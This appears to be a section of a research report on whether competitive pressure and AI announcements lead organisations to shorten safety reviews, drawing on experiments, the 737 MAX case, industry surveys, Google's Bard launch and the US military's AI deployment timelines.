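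The result in the paper's title is less secure. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.3 (*p* = 0.048), but this effect was significant only when the analysis accounted for each player's first choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, with more risk-taking by those who were ahead. A simpler analysis of all these situations combined also showed slightly more risk-taking among those who were ahead. One reason may be that Unsafe choices move a player forward, so people who like risk tend to end up ahead. This could hide a real effect of falling behind.

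An exploratory result like this is a good reason to run another experiment, but it doesn't settle the question. Researchers who test 20 predictors with no real effect have a 64% chance of finding at least one that is significant at the 5% level. The effect of position would not be significant after a standard correction for two tests. The opponent's choice had a *p*-value of 0.001 or 0.002, which would still be significant after a correction for 20. But its effect is smaller in the regression that the researchers had planned in advance, where the coefficient is 0.28 (an odds ratio of about 1.3) and falls just short of significance.

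The opponent's choice is also partly a reaction to what the player did earlier, so Fernández Domingos and Han caution against reading the coefficients as causal effects. A new experiment could remove that reaction by pairing people with a computer that chooses at random. Every player in this experiment had a rival, so the results cannot show that competition made people less safe. A new experiment could also include players without a rival for comparison.

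Firms differ from these players in ways that could make them more careful or less so. A player risked a couple of pounds and could harm nobody else, but a hospital that deploys a faulty system may harm patients. The hospital also answers to regulators, courts and its own doctors, all of whom may object to a hurried launch. But a player who took a risk also bore the loss, whereas an executive who orders an early launch may have left the job before anything goes wrong. Players also saw exactly how safe their opponent had been, while deployers usually cannot see this about their competitors.

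### Faster and poorer work in structural biology

Better evidence that competition lowers quality comes from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and compete to publish each one first. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied 16,215 structures that university and industry scientists had deposited in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. The archive scores each structure on measures such as how well it fits the experimental data, so quality can be measured without relying on anyone's opinion of the paper.

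Hill and Stein estimated how important each project had looked before it began by predicting its citations from facts available at the time, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. Projects at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were about 60% more likely to end up in a race between teams than projects at the 10th. Scientists also finished the more promising projects about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of the work was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

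Important proteins may simply be harder to work on, but adjusting for protein size reduced the estimate by only about 10%. Hill and Stein also compared these scientists with publicly funded groups whose task was to map as many kinds of protein as possible. Those groups published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for the other scientists, so they had less to gain from being first. The quality of their work also fell as projects became more promising, but much less steeply, and they spent slightly longer on the promising ones. The difference between the two kinds of scientist implies that competition lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations. On a bell curve, that would move a structure from the 50th percentile to about the 34th.

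Structures that ended up in a race were hardly worse than those that did not, which fits less well with the other results. Hill and Stein argue that scientists respond to the risk of a race rather than to actual races, because teams work in secret and have to guess whether they have rivals. To estimate the effect of that risk, they used the fact that human proteins attract more competition than those of other species. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, and the corresponding fall in quality was 0.2 standard deviations. That estimate depends on the assumption that competition is the only reason for the difference in quality.

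Scientists rushed even though the penalty for coming second was moderate. According to Kellogg Insight (2025), the second team was nearly 20% less likely to publish in a top journal, and its papers received 21% fewer citations. A deployer that launches second may face a similar penalty.

Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment, which comes closest to measuring how people change their own checks. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. A randomly chosen half read that another team was probably working on something very similar, and the others read that this was unlikely. Each person then said how long the project would take and which of six checks they would carry out, such as repeating the main experiment or reviewing the code.

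When a rival was likely, the planned time fell from 17 months to 11 (34%), but the score for planned checks fell by only 3.4%. The more substantial checks, repeating and adding experiments, fell by 5% to 10%. Scientists in most of the other fields that Hill and Stein surveyed responded in the same direction.

The gap between 34% and 3.4% is another reason not to judge a safety review by its length alone. These scientists may have saved some of the time by cutting idle periods and some by doing the same checks less thoroughly. A yes-or-no question about each check cannot detect a loss of thoroughness. About one in ten of the structural biologists invited completed the survey, and people may not like to admit that they would skip a check.

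Later teams usually corrected the poor work by solving the same structure again, which Hill and Stein estimate has cost a total of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. A hospital can also replace a poor AI system, but by then the system will have been used on patients.

### The A320neo and the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is a well-documented case in which a rival's announcement preceded a failure of safety review. Airbus announced the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its best-selling aircraft, in December 2010. Boeing committed to a new version of its own best-seller, the 737, in August 2011. American regulators certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, and two crashed less than five months apart in 2018 and 2019.

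A congressional inquiry found "tremendous financial pressure" on Boeing to compete with the A320neo, according to The Hill's *House report rips Boeing, FAA over mistakes before 737 Max crashes*. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how pressure over costs and the schedule reached the people doing the work. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room. In 2012, Boeing cut 2,000 hours from the repeat testing of the aircraft's electronics to save money. It also rejected an engineer's proposal for an extra airspeed indicator because of the cost and because pilots might have needed simulator training.

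The pressure also weakened the reviewers. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lets some Boeing employees do checks on its behalf. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Four of these employees knew that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS, the software involved in both crashes, activated unexpectedly in a simulator. The pilot had called the result "catastrophic". The committee found no evidence that any of the four told the FAA. At Boeing's request, FAA managers also overruled their own technical experts, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020).

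The review was weak even though more than five years passed between Boeing's decision and certification. Levin (2020) reported in *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says* that the crashes killed 346 people and led to the aircraft being grounded and billions of dollars in losses. Losses on that scale should have deterred any company that foresaw them from accepting a weak review, but Boeing's engineers had wrongly assumed that pilots would react quickly enough. They were like the insurers who believe that the chance of failure is 5%.

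We can't tell from a single case how Boeing would have tested the aircraft if Airbus had not launched the A320neo. Boeing might have cut costs anyway, and the committee also blames poor oversight by the FAA. We know so much about this race because it ended in disaster and Congress investigated it, which Congress does not do when a race ends well. The case also differs from AI deployment because Boeing was designing a product, while companies that deploy AI usually buy it.

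### When buyers can see the difference

Competition can also reward safety if buyers can tell which products are safe. In the first version of the insurance example, suppose customers can check whether an insurer has reviewed its system, and some of them, worth £3 million, prefer one that has. An insurer that skips review while its rival reviews now earns £7m − £3m = £4 million, less than the £5 million it would earn by reviewing. If its rival skips, it earns £1m + £3m = £4 million by reviewing, more than the £3 million it would earn by skipping too. Both insurers therefore review their systems without a regulator requiring it. Any amount above £2 million would have the same effect.

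With the 737 MAX, by contrast, Boeing got the FAA's approval to remove references to MCAS from the pilots' operating manual, so airlines could hardly have chosen a rival aircraft because of how MCAS worked.

People may still rush work when others can check its quality, if being first brings greater rewards. Anyone can look up the quality of a protein structure, but scientists still rushed because journals and other researchers gave more credit to whoever came first. Similarly, if patients or investors reward the first hospital with a new AI system and pay little attention to the system's test results, publishing those results will do little to slow the race.

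A failure can also hurt firms that did nothing wrong. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust in AI and hold back its adoption. If customers cannot tell a careful insurer from a careless one, one insurer's failure may drive them away from both, and the careful insurer will have paid for a review without getting the benefit. It would then have good reason to want both its own review and its rival's made public.

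## Do deployers say that they cut safety review?

Many managers say they have felt pressured to approve AI systems despite security concerns, and some say their organisations relax particular controls to move faster. Researchers have rarely asked them whether reviews became shorter or less thorough. In two surveys repeated a year later, organisations reported checking their AI tools more than they had the year before. Most of the evidence comes from companies that sell security products, consulting or AI software, and it concerns expectations and adoption, the second and third links in the chain, more than review itself.

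### Pressure to approve

*Organizations Overlook AI Risk as Governance Fails to Keep Up* (2026), a March press release from TrendAI, reports that 67% of 3,700 business and IT decision-makers in 23 countries had felt pressured to approve AI despite security concerns. One in seven described those concerns as "extreme" but said they were overridden to keep pace with competitors and internal demand. TrendAI, the business security arm of Trend Micro, sells software for securing AI and commissioned the polling firm Sapio Research to run the survey.

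The release does not give the survey question's wording. *Australian boards pressured to rush AI despite risks* (Lagonsin, 2026) gives the closest account, reporting that 66% of Australian business decision-makers had felt pressure to approve AI projects "that posed potential security or compliance risks". Almost any AI system poses a potential risk, so a manager could truthfully agree after a single email urging approval. Managers who felt pressure also did not necessarily give in to it. Some could have refused, and others could have approved the system after a full review.

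The one in seven come closer to reporting a cut in safety review, because in their cases somebody overrode a serious concern. They could be about 530 people, if the share is of all respondents, or about 350, if it is only of those who felt pressured.

Delinea sells identity security, meaning controls on which people and programs can enter a company's systems and what they can do there. It surveyed more than 2,000 IT decision-makers who were using or piloting AI. Delinea's *90% of Organizations Pressure Security Teams to Loosen Identity Controls for AI* (2026) gives the main result in its title. SecurityBrief US reported that two in three respondents said their organisations do not consistently enforce controls when security conflicts with business speed.

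That second answer is about conduct as well as pressure, so it is some of the most direct survey evidence that deployers give up safeguards for speed. But "not consistently" could mean one lapse a year or constant neglect. Access controls also apply throughout a system's life, so a company could loosen them and still test the system thoroughly before launch.

Speed was also the most common complaint in Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey* (2025). Pacific AI, an AI governance company, sponsored the survey, which collected 351 responses online between 14 February and 29 May 2025, partly through the two companies' newsletters. Most of the analysis covers the 316 people whose organisations had some interest in generative AI. The priority given to speed to market held back AI governance according to 45% of respondents and 56% of technical leaders. Lack of budget (34%) and lack of knowledge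 (33%) were the next most common answers overall.

An organisation held back in this way may still test each system it deploys, because AI governance also includes writing policies, training staff and planning for incidents. The survey also found little sign of a general rush. About 61% of respondents said their organisations were still evaluating or experimenting with generative AI, and 42% planned only one or two new uses in the following year.

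### Speed or exhaustive vetting

EY's *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) reports a survey of 500 leaders, all at director level or above in American technology companies with at least 5,000 employees. Atomik Research ran the survey between 30 January and 17 February 2026 for EY, an accounting and consulting firm that advises companies on AI. Asked which of two approaches their organisation favoured, 85% said it prioritised speed to market and managed regulatory and ethical risks as the technology evolved in use. The other 15% said it prioritised "exhaustive pre-launch vetting and total regulatory alignment".

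The two answers add up to 100%, so the executives apparently had no middle option. A company might test every system for six weeks, launch it and then fix the smaller faults. Its executives would probably choose the first answer, because six weeks of testing is not exhaustive. The result shows which description executives thought was closer to the truth, not that 85% of companies had cut their reviews. Technology companies also build AI systems, so some executives may have been thinking of their own products rather than systems they had bought.

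The executives also reported that 52% of AI projects in individual departments run without formal approval or oversight. They can only guess how many projects nobody has registered, but even a rough estimate matters because a project without approval may have had no safety review and would not appear in a company's records of how long its reviews take. 70% of the executives said that a central operation manages AI approvals. The two figures are compatible if departments often bypass the central operation, which would be an example of the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described.

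Half the executives EY surveyed said that their AI governance or ethics leaders could independently halt a high-priority or revenue-generating project that failed safety and ethical standards. Another 42% said that the board or chief executive would have to intervene or approve the halt. In those companies, whoever decides whether to stop a launch may also be under the most pressure to go ahead. A single survey cannot show whether reviewers used to have more power.

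Grant Thornton, another accounting and advisory firm, surveyed 950 senior business leaders in ten industries between 23 February and 18 March 2026. Its *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026) found that 78% lacked strong confidence that they could pass an independent audit of their AI governance within 90 days. That figure would include executives who were fairly but not very confident. The survey involved no audits, and Grant Thornton cautions that the answers are self-reported perceptions.

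Only 7% of respondents whose organisations were still piloting AI were very confident of passing an audit, compared with 74% of those whose organisations had fully integrated it. If haste had weakened review most in the companies that deployed most, we might expect those companies to be less confident. Grant Thornton concludes that good governance lets companies adopt AI faster, but companies may also build up their governance because they are using more AI. Executives who exaggerate how well they have integrated AI may also exaggerate their readiness for an audit.

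### Where executives say the pressure comes from

Executives most often say the pressure to adopt AI comes from competitors and their own boards. Grant Thornton's respondents named competitors' moves as the biggest external pressure. IBM, which sells AI systems and consulting, worked with Oxford Economics to survey 2,000 chief executives in 33 countries between February and April 2025. According to APMdigest's *CEOs Double Down on AI While Navigating Enterprise Hurdles*, 64% said the risk of falling behind leads them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understand their value.

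IBM's question was about the value of technologies in general, not their safety. A chief executive might buy an AI system early and then have it tested for a year. When asked about adopting technology, only 37% of respondents said it was better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow".

For *Split Decisions* (2026), Boston Consulting Group, which advises companies on adopting AI, surveyed 351 chief executives and 274 board members in March 2026. All were from companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue. Of the chief executives, 61% agreed with the statement "My board is rushing AI transformation," and more than half of them said that boards needed a better understanding of the gap between headline hype and reality. One wanted the board to "stop watching the fake business news in the media".

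This is some of the closest survey evidence to the second link, in which announcements change what boards expect. But boards read articles by consultants and journalists as well as developers' announcements, and BCG did not ask which had impressed them. The survey also cannot show whether the boards or the chief executives were right. The Next Web's *Most CEOs think their boards are rushing AI* points out that some of these boards may have good reason to push and that some chief executives may be slow.

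BCG also suggests that board members who know less about AI feel more urgency. The accompanying chart covers only the board members who were "uncertain" of their AI knowledge, about five people (2% of the 274).

Reported pressure varies widely between regions. In an earlier survey, BCG's *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026), 640 chief executives chose which of several statements best reflected how they felt about investing in AI.

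| Region | Confident that AI will pay off | Pressured to act or risk falling behind |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 44% | 26% |
| United States | 52% | 23% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain | 61% | 19% |
| Middle East and Africa | 63% | 15% |
| Japan | 70% | 20% |
| Greater China | 73% | 8% |
| India | 76% | 3% |

Chief executives chose the one statement that fitted best, so those who felt both confident and pressured would probably appear only in the first column. Some of the regional difference in pressure may therefore come from differences in optimism. Even in Britain, about three-quarters of chief executives did not choose pressure.

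The low figure for Greater China is surprising after the rush to deploy DeepSeek in Chinese hospitals. BCG surveyed mostly private businesses with large revenues, so the hospitals may have felt pressure that these businesses did not. Hospitals may also have hurried out of enthusiasm, which a survey about pressure would not measure. A hospital director who is sure that a system works may see little point in a long review.

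### Fears of moving too soon

Two 2026 surveys of chief executives found the same percentage for what look like opposite fears. In Cisco's *How CEOs see AI in 2026* (2026), 65% of 2,500 chief executives feared their business was missing opportunities because of a lack of investment. Cisco sells the networking equipment that companies need to run AI. In Dataiku's *78% of CEOs Say AI Could Cost Them Their Job* (2026), 65% worried more about investing too much while vendors competed intensely and none clearly led, and the other 35% worried more about investing too little while they waited for winners to emerge. Dataiku sells a platform for managing AI from many vendors.

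Both results can be true, because a person can worry about missing out and worry even more about signing a long contract with the wrong supplier. The chief executives in Cisco's survey reported one fear, while those in Dataiku's had to say which of two was greater. Each result also helps its sponsor's sales. The Dataiku figure comes from a Harris Poll of 900 chief executives in eight countries, all at companies with more than $500 million in revenue, between 2 February and 2 March 2026. The question was about money and suppliers, not safety, but a fear of committing too early is still a reason to wait.

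In the same poll, 51% of chief executives said they had delayed AI projects because of uncertainty about regulation, up from 37% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of American chief executives whose boards were pressing for measurable results from AI rose from 61% to 72%. Delays and board pressure seem to have increased together, which suggests that pressure does not always lead to haste.

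Technical staff report delays too. In another Harris Poll, Dataiku (2026) found that 85% of chief information officers had seen AI projects delayed or stopped before production because nobody could adequately trace or explain what the system did. Virtualization Review (2025) reported that 52% of data leaders had delayed or blocked AI agents for lack of transparency. A working safety review would sometimes block an agent that cannot explain its conclusions. But Dataiku sells tools for explaining and auditing AI, so it benefits when customers think this problem is common.

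The most detailed evidence that review still restrains deployment is in *The ultimate enterprise AI governance report* (2026) by Zapier, which sells software for automating work. In the first quarter of 2026, the research firm NewtonX surveyed 100 leaders and 100 practitioners for the report, at companies with at least 1,000 employees in the United States, Canada and Europe. Three-quarters of the practitioners, who were managers, team leads and senior technical staff, said that AI systems go into production within defined governance processes. Among the leaders, 93% said that governance constraints at least occasionally stop AI projects from reaching production.

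Zapier's "at least occasionally" is as loose as TrendAI's "have felt pressured", since one abandoned project in several years would count. A governance constraint could also be a missing signature rather than a failed test. But Zapier also asked what happens when governance and delivery conflict, and 81% of practitioners said that reducing risk takes priority, even if delivery is slower.

The practitioners gave a less reassuring picture when asked what they do if governance slows a project down:

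| Practitioners' response | Share |
|---|---|
| Put exceptions or temporary controls in place | 45% |
| Reduce the scope of the project | 31% |
| Pause until the project meets the requirements | 19% |
| Carry on with the risk unresolved | 5% |

Only the last answer clearly describes a safety review that failed. Reducing a system's scope may make it safer, for example if a hospital stops using it for diagnosis and keeps it only for writing letters. The first answer is ambiguous, because a temporary control might be a doctor checking every output, while an exception might be permission to skip the test.

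Leaders were more likely than practitioners to say that teams faced with such delays wait for approval, though only 44% of leaders said so. Leaders were also less likely to agree that AI governance forces trade-offs between speed and safety or risk (53%, compared with 79% of practitioners), but the two groups answered differently worded questions. Surveys of chief executives may therefore miss some of the shortcuts that their staff take.

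### How "extreme" concerns spread to two-thirds of managers

TrendAI's figures were not always repeated accurately. Its American release said that 67% of respondents had felt pressured to approve AI despite security concerns, and it used the word "extreme" only for the one in seven. Knowles (2026), in *TrendAI flags agentic AI risks in enterprise deployment*, reported the two figures separately, but ITdaily's *Organizations ignore AI risks due to rapid deployment without governance* combined them, reporting that 67% were under pressure to authorise AI projects "even when security risks are labeled as 'extreme'".

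On that reading, nearly 2,500 of the 3,700 respondents had felt pressed to approve something they considered extremely risky. By TrendAI's own figure, the number was about 530 at most. ITdaily also wrote that only one in seven considered the concerns decisive, while the rest brushed them aside. That nearly reverses the original, in which the one in seven were the people whose extreme concerns were overridden.

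A smaller difference between the accounts is who overrode the concerns. The American release says only that they were "overridden". In another version of TrendAI's release, the respondents were "overriding them", and in Daily Tribune's *Firms rush AI rollout despite security risks* (2026) they "still moved forward". A security manager loses the power to stop a launch if her boss ignores her warning, but not if she ignores her own doubts. TrendAI's two versions also differ on some numbers, such as the share of respondents with only moderate confidence in their understanding of AI law, which is 64% in one and 55% in the other.

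Press coverage also dropped qualifications from other surveys' findings. Delinea found that organisations pressure security teams to loosen controls, but Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Forces Trade-Off Between Speed and Identity Security, Study Finds* (2026) says that organisations are "forcing" them to. Grant Thornton found that 78% of executives lacked strong confidence that their company could pass an audit, but Axios' *The work AI boom is outrunning oversight* reports that nearly eight in ten say it couldn't.

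Sponsors can overstate their own results too. Grant Thornton asked executives what had made AI underperform, and 46% chose "governance or compliance barriers", according to Journal of Accountancy's *AI and governance issues*. Grant Thornton's report calls these governance and compliance "failures" and treats the figure as evidence of too little checking, though some executives may have meant that reviews took too long. Gradient Flow likewise writes that nearly half of teams "admit to prioritizing speed over safety", though its respondents had only named speed as an obstacle to governance.

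### What sponsored surveys can establish

Most of these sponsors sell a remedy for the problem they measured. Grant Thornton's *Technology industry* (2026), a companion to its main report, says "we help organizations overcome the barriers it identified". Sponsors may also help write the questions. Aembit, which sells access controls for AI agents, paid for a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 IT and security professionals and helped develop the questionnaire.

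A commercial interest affects which questions a sponsor asks, which answers it offers and which results it puts in the headline, but does not make the responses false. When sponsors with different interests get similar results, the agreement is therefore stronger evidence than either result alone. TrendAI gains if safeguards look weak, and Zapier gains if manual reviews look slow, yet respondents to both surveys describe a conflict between speed and caution, so that conflict is probably real and common.

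The percentages are less reliable. EY gives a margin of error of 4 percentage points, but this covers only random sampling error, not differences between people who answer online business surveys and people who don't. Gradient Flow recruited readers of AI newsletters, who may notice governance problems more than most people do. Respondents may also misreport in either direction. A manager might hide that she skipped a test, while a security officer who wants a bigger budget might exaggerate the pressure.

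A larger difficulty is that most of the questions about pressure have no earlier results to compare with. Security staff probably felt pressed to approve cloud storage and mobile phones as well. Without knowing how many felt that way in 2021, we cannot tell how much of TrendAI's 67% is due to AI, let alone to announcements about it. None of the published results show how long a review took before and after a developer's announcement. Zapier came closest to measuring time, and found that governance delays add at least nine hours a month to the workload of 67% of practitioners. This suggests reviews still take up people's time, but it does not show whether they take more or less than they used to.

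### Two surveys that were repeated

The World Economic Forum has asked organisations two years running whether they have a process for checking that AI tools are secure before using them. In its *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, 64% said yes, up from 37% in the 2025 edition. The 64% is made up of 40% that review their tools periodically and 24% that assess them once. About a third still had no such process.

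This is hard to reconcile with the idea that organisations in general were abandoning review. But many may have had no review process before, and a new process can be quick and shallow. An organisation that replaced a careful informal check with a ten-minute form would have changed its answer from no to yes. The mix of organisations that answered may also have changed.

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) offers better evidence, drawn from a federally funded supplement to the American Hospital Association's annual survey. The supplement covers predictive AI linked to patients' electronic records, such as a program that estimates who is likely to return to hospital. The share of American hospitals using such systems rose from 66% in 2023 to 71% in 2024.

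| Hospitals using predictive AI that evaluated | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| At least a few models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| All or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| At least a few models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| All or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |

The number of hospitals that evaluated any models hardly changed, but those hospitals evaluated more of their models. Adoption and review grew in the same year, while AI developers were announcing new models every few months.

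Chang and colleagues received replies from 58% of the hospitals they surveyed in 2023 and 51% in 2024, high rates for a survey of this kind, and they weighted the answers to account for those that did not reply. One person, typically the chief information officer, answered for each hospital. In 2024, 15% of these respondents did not know whether their hospital evaluated its models for accuracy.

The survey measured how many models hospitals checked, not how long or how thoroughly they checked each one. A hospital that halved the time it spent on each model to cover all of them would appear to have improved. The announcements of those years were also mainly about generative AI, and hospitals may have treated a new chatbot differently from an established risk score.

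### Questions that would test the claim

A better survey would ask about one particular system, because people remember events more reliably than general tendencies. These questions cover the three ways of cutting a review and the harm that might follow:

1. On what dates did the review of your most recent AI system begin and end, and on how many of those days was someone working on it?
2. Which tests did you plan, and which did you complete before launch?
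3. Had anyone fixed the launch date before the review began?
4. In the past year, how many AI systems did reviewers refuse or send back, and how often did an executive overrule them?
5. Did anyone ask for the review to go faster, and what reason did they give?
6. What serious faults appeared in the first six months of use?

The fifth question should not mention announcements, because respondents who are offered that reason may accept it without having thought of it before. Researchers could then sort the replies into categories such as developers' announcements, competitors' adoption and customers' deadlines. They should question reviewers and project managers separately, because Zapier's two groups described their companies so differently. If they surveyed the same organisations every three months, they could compare reviews from before and after an announcement, both in the industries it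 concerned and in others.

Managers may be reluctant to admit that they skipped a test, even anonymously. A *list experiment* reduces this problem because no manager has to admit it individually. Half the managers see four harmless statements, such as "We changed software supplier last year", and report only how many are true. The other half see the same four plus "We skipped a planned safety test to launch on time". If the first half report 1.9 true statements on average and the second half report 2.2, about 30% of managers skipped a test.

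None of this would show what a manager would have done without the announcement. To find out, researchers could adapt Hill and Stein's experiment with structural biologists. They would give every manager the same description of an AI system and ask for a review plan stating how many days the review would take, which tests it would include and who could refuse the launch. A third of the managers, chosen at random, would first read that the developer had announced a new capability, and another third that a competitor had started using the system. Because the system would be the same, any difference between the groups' plans would be due to the news. The experiment would measure planned reviews rather than actual ones, but it would address safety review directly, which most of the questions about pressure do not.

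## What happened to review in particular industries?

Google's rushed response to ChatGPT in 2023 is the best evidence that a rival's announcement can weaken safety review, because employees described how a manager overruled reviewers. Among organizations that deploy AI, the US military provides the best evidence. Its leaders demanded faster deployment, citing the pace of new AI models as a reason, but security checks continued and several products arrived months late. The other cases are weaker evidence for the claim, and large banks are evidence against its strongest form.

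| Rank | Case | Tie to an announcement | What happened to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google, 2023 | Strong: managers reacted to ChatGPT within weeks | Employees say a manager overruled reviewers |
| 2 | US military, 2026 | Fairly strong: a 30-day clock starts when a developer releases a model | Leaders attacked testing rules, but security checks continued |
| 3 | Chinese hospitals, 2025 | Strong for adoption | Hospitals published little, so mostly unknown |
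| 4 | Legal information, 2026 | Timing only | Unknown |
| 5 | American hospitals | None shown | Hospitals tested more of their predictive models |
| 6 | American banks | None shown | Two large banks reportedly kept validating generative AI |

A case ranks higher if there is good evidence that an announcement changed what the organisation did, and if that evidence covers the review as well as the decision to adopt.

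### Google's answer to ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google had a comparable language model, LaMDA, but had not put it on general release. Within two months, its managers were planning quicker reviews. The *New York Times* article *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin for A.I. Fight* (Grant, 2023) reported that a company presentation described a "Green Lane" for approving AI products faster, and that Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March, 111 days after ChatGPT's release.

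That March, two Google reviewers tried to stop the launch because they believed Bard made inaccurate and dangerous statements, according to Grant and Weise (2023) in *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution*. For Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say*, Alba and Love (2023) interviewed 18 current and former employees and read internal documents. They reported that Jen Gennai, Google's AI governance lead, had overruled a risk evaluation that found Bard was not ready. One employee had warned that Bard's advice on scuba diving could lead to serious injury or death.

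Gennai disputed this account. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who decided to go ahead. Google called Bard an experiment and at first made users join a waiting list, so the objections may have changed how it launched, even if they didn't change when. Employees who speak to reporters may also be unhappier than their colleagues.

Still, only the Google case combines a rival's release on a known date, a plan soon afterwards to speed up reviews, and reports that a manager overruled the people who had assessed the risks. Its main weakness as evidence is that Google was launching its own model. Google also had a search business to defend, so it had far more to lose by waiting than a hospital or an insurer usually does.

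### The US military's 30-day target

In a strategy memo dated 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the AI office of the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, to agree a delivery schedule with vendors so that it could deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release (Department of War, 2026). He made this a primary criterion for choosing which models to buy.

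The target does not require the department to deploy every new model, and Hegseth did not say how many of the 30 days testers would have. If the security tests take 45 days, the department could cut them, which would weaken the review. It could also keep the full tests and either miss the target or get the model from the vendor at least 15 days before the public does.

But Hegseth also attacked review directly. He told the department to eliminate "blockers", including testing, certification and the *authority to operate*, the official permission to run software on a government network after a security assessment. He set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by law. The AI office must report each month how fast the main AI projects are deploying. He also wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In a speech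 quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department would now treat barriers in testing and authorisation as "operational risks".

Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government procurement law, told WashingtonExec (2026) that 30 days was an extraordinary pace for a department that had spent years building frameworks for testing. She also pointed out that the memo mentions no compensating controls, meaning safeguards to replace the ones the board waives.

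The connection to developers' announcements is unusually explicit in Hegseth's memo. He described military AI as a race fuelled by the pace of commercial innovation, and wrote that the department could not work with models that were months or years old. Each public release therefore puts the department under new time pressure to adopt the latest model. The memo is good evidence that releases changed what a powerful official expected (the second of the five links) and that he wanted faster adoption and lighter review (the third and fourth).

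His other reasons in the memo were foreign adversaries, the president's policy of American dominance in AI and a general dislike of bureaucracy. The push for speed was older than the memo. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) describes the memo as the department's third AI strategy in four years and notes that the Biden administration's 2023 version also emphasised rapid adoption of commercial models.

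Further down the hierarchy, the pressure was coercive in DiMaggio and Powell's sense. In January, the Navy ordered its organisations and commands to move to GenAI.mil, the department's portal for AI tools, by 30 April, according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026). So a naval officer who switched that spring may have had no opinion about the latest model. Gavin Kliger, the department's chief data officer, nevertheless called the portal's growth "organic" in Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026).

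### How long new models took to reach the military

Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) contrasts the 30-day target with the 18 months that Microsoft took to make OpenAI's GPT-4 available on a top-secret network, but the two figures measure different things. By May 2024, Microsoft had been working on the project for about 18 months, according to Nextgov's *Microsoft deploys air-gapped AI for classified defense, intelligence customers* (2024), so it must have started around November 2022, about four months before OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public. Much of the work was building a system cut off from the internet, the first of its kind.

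The government had not finished its review when the 18 months ended, either. Microsoft had installed GPT-4, but the government had not yet accredited it for top-secret work. DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (2024) reported that William Chappell, a Microsoft technology chief, declined to predict when accreditation would come because the government controls that process.

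It is fairer to count from the day each model became available to the public.

| Model | Public release | Available to the military | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, top-secret cloud | March 2023 | May 2024, for testing only | About 14 months |
| GPT-4o, top-secret cloud | May 2024 | January 2025, accredited | About 8 months |
| GPT-5.2, secret and top-secret clouds | 11 December 2025 | 15 January 2026 | 35 days |
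| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GenAI.mil | February 2026 | April 2026 | About 8 weeks |

By 15 January, the gap had shrunk from 14 months to five weeks. Hegseth's memo was dated only six days earlier, so it can hardly have caused the change. One likely reason is that Microsoft could reuse earlier approvals. The government had authorised Microsoft's whole OpenAI service for top-secret work a year earlier, according to DefenseScoop's *OpenAI’s GPT-4o gets green light for top secret use*, so Microsoft was adding GPT-5.2 to a service that had already passed.

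Customers' impatience may have been another reason. Microsoft's *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure* (2026) says that government customers had asked for faster access and that working with them had led to an accelerated release. It does not say which tests were run on the new model or whether any were skipped.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached GenAI.mil about eight weeks after commercial customers got it, nearly four weeks later than the 30-day standard allows. But users had already been trying it in preview for several weeks. If the preview counts as deployment and lasted at least 26 days, the department met its target. Measuring the effect of a deadline requires defining deployment first, because an organisation under pressure can meet the deadline by relabelling a trial.

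Products from new vendors took much longer. When GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, officials said that OpenAI's ChatGPT, xAI's Grok and Anthropic's Claude would soon follow, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). ChatGPT and Grok went live almost nine months later, on 31 August 2026. OpenAI had announced the plan on 9 February, 29 weeks before the launch. Nextgov reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) that work on the military version of ChatGPT began that month and that an OpenAI official had expected it to be ready in early July.

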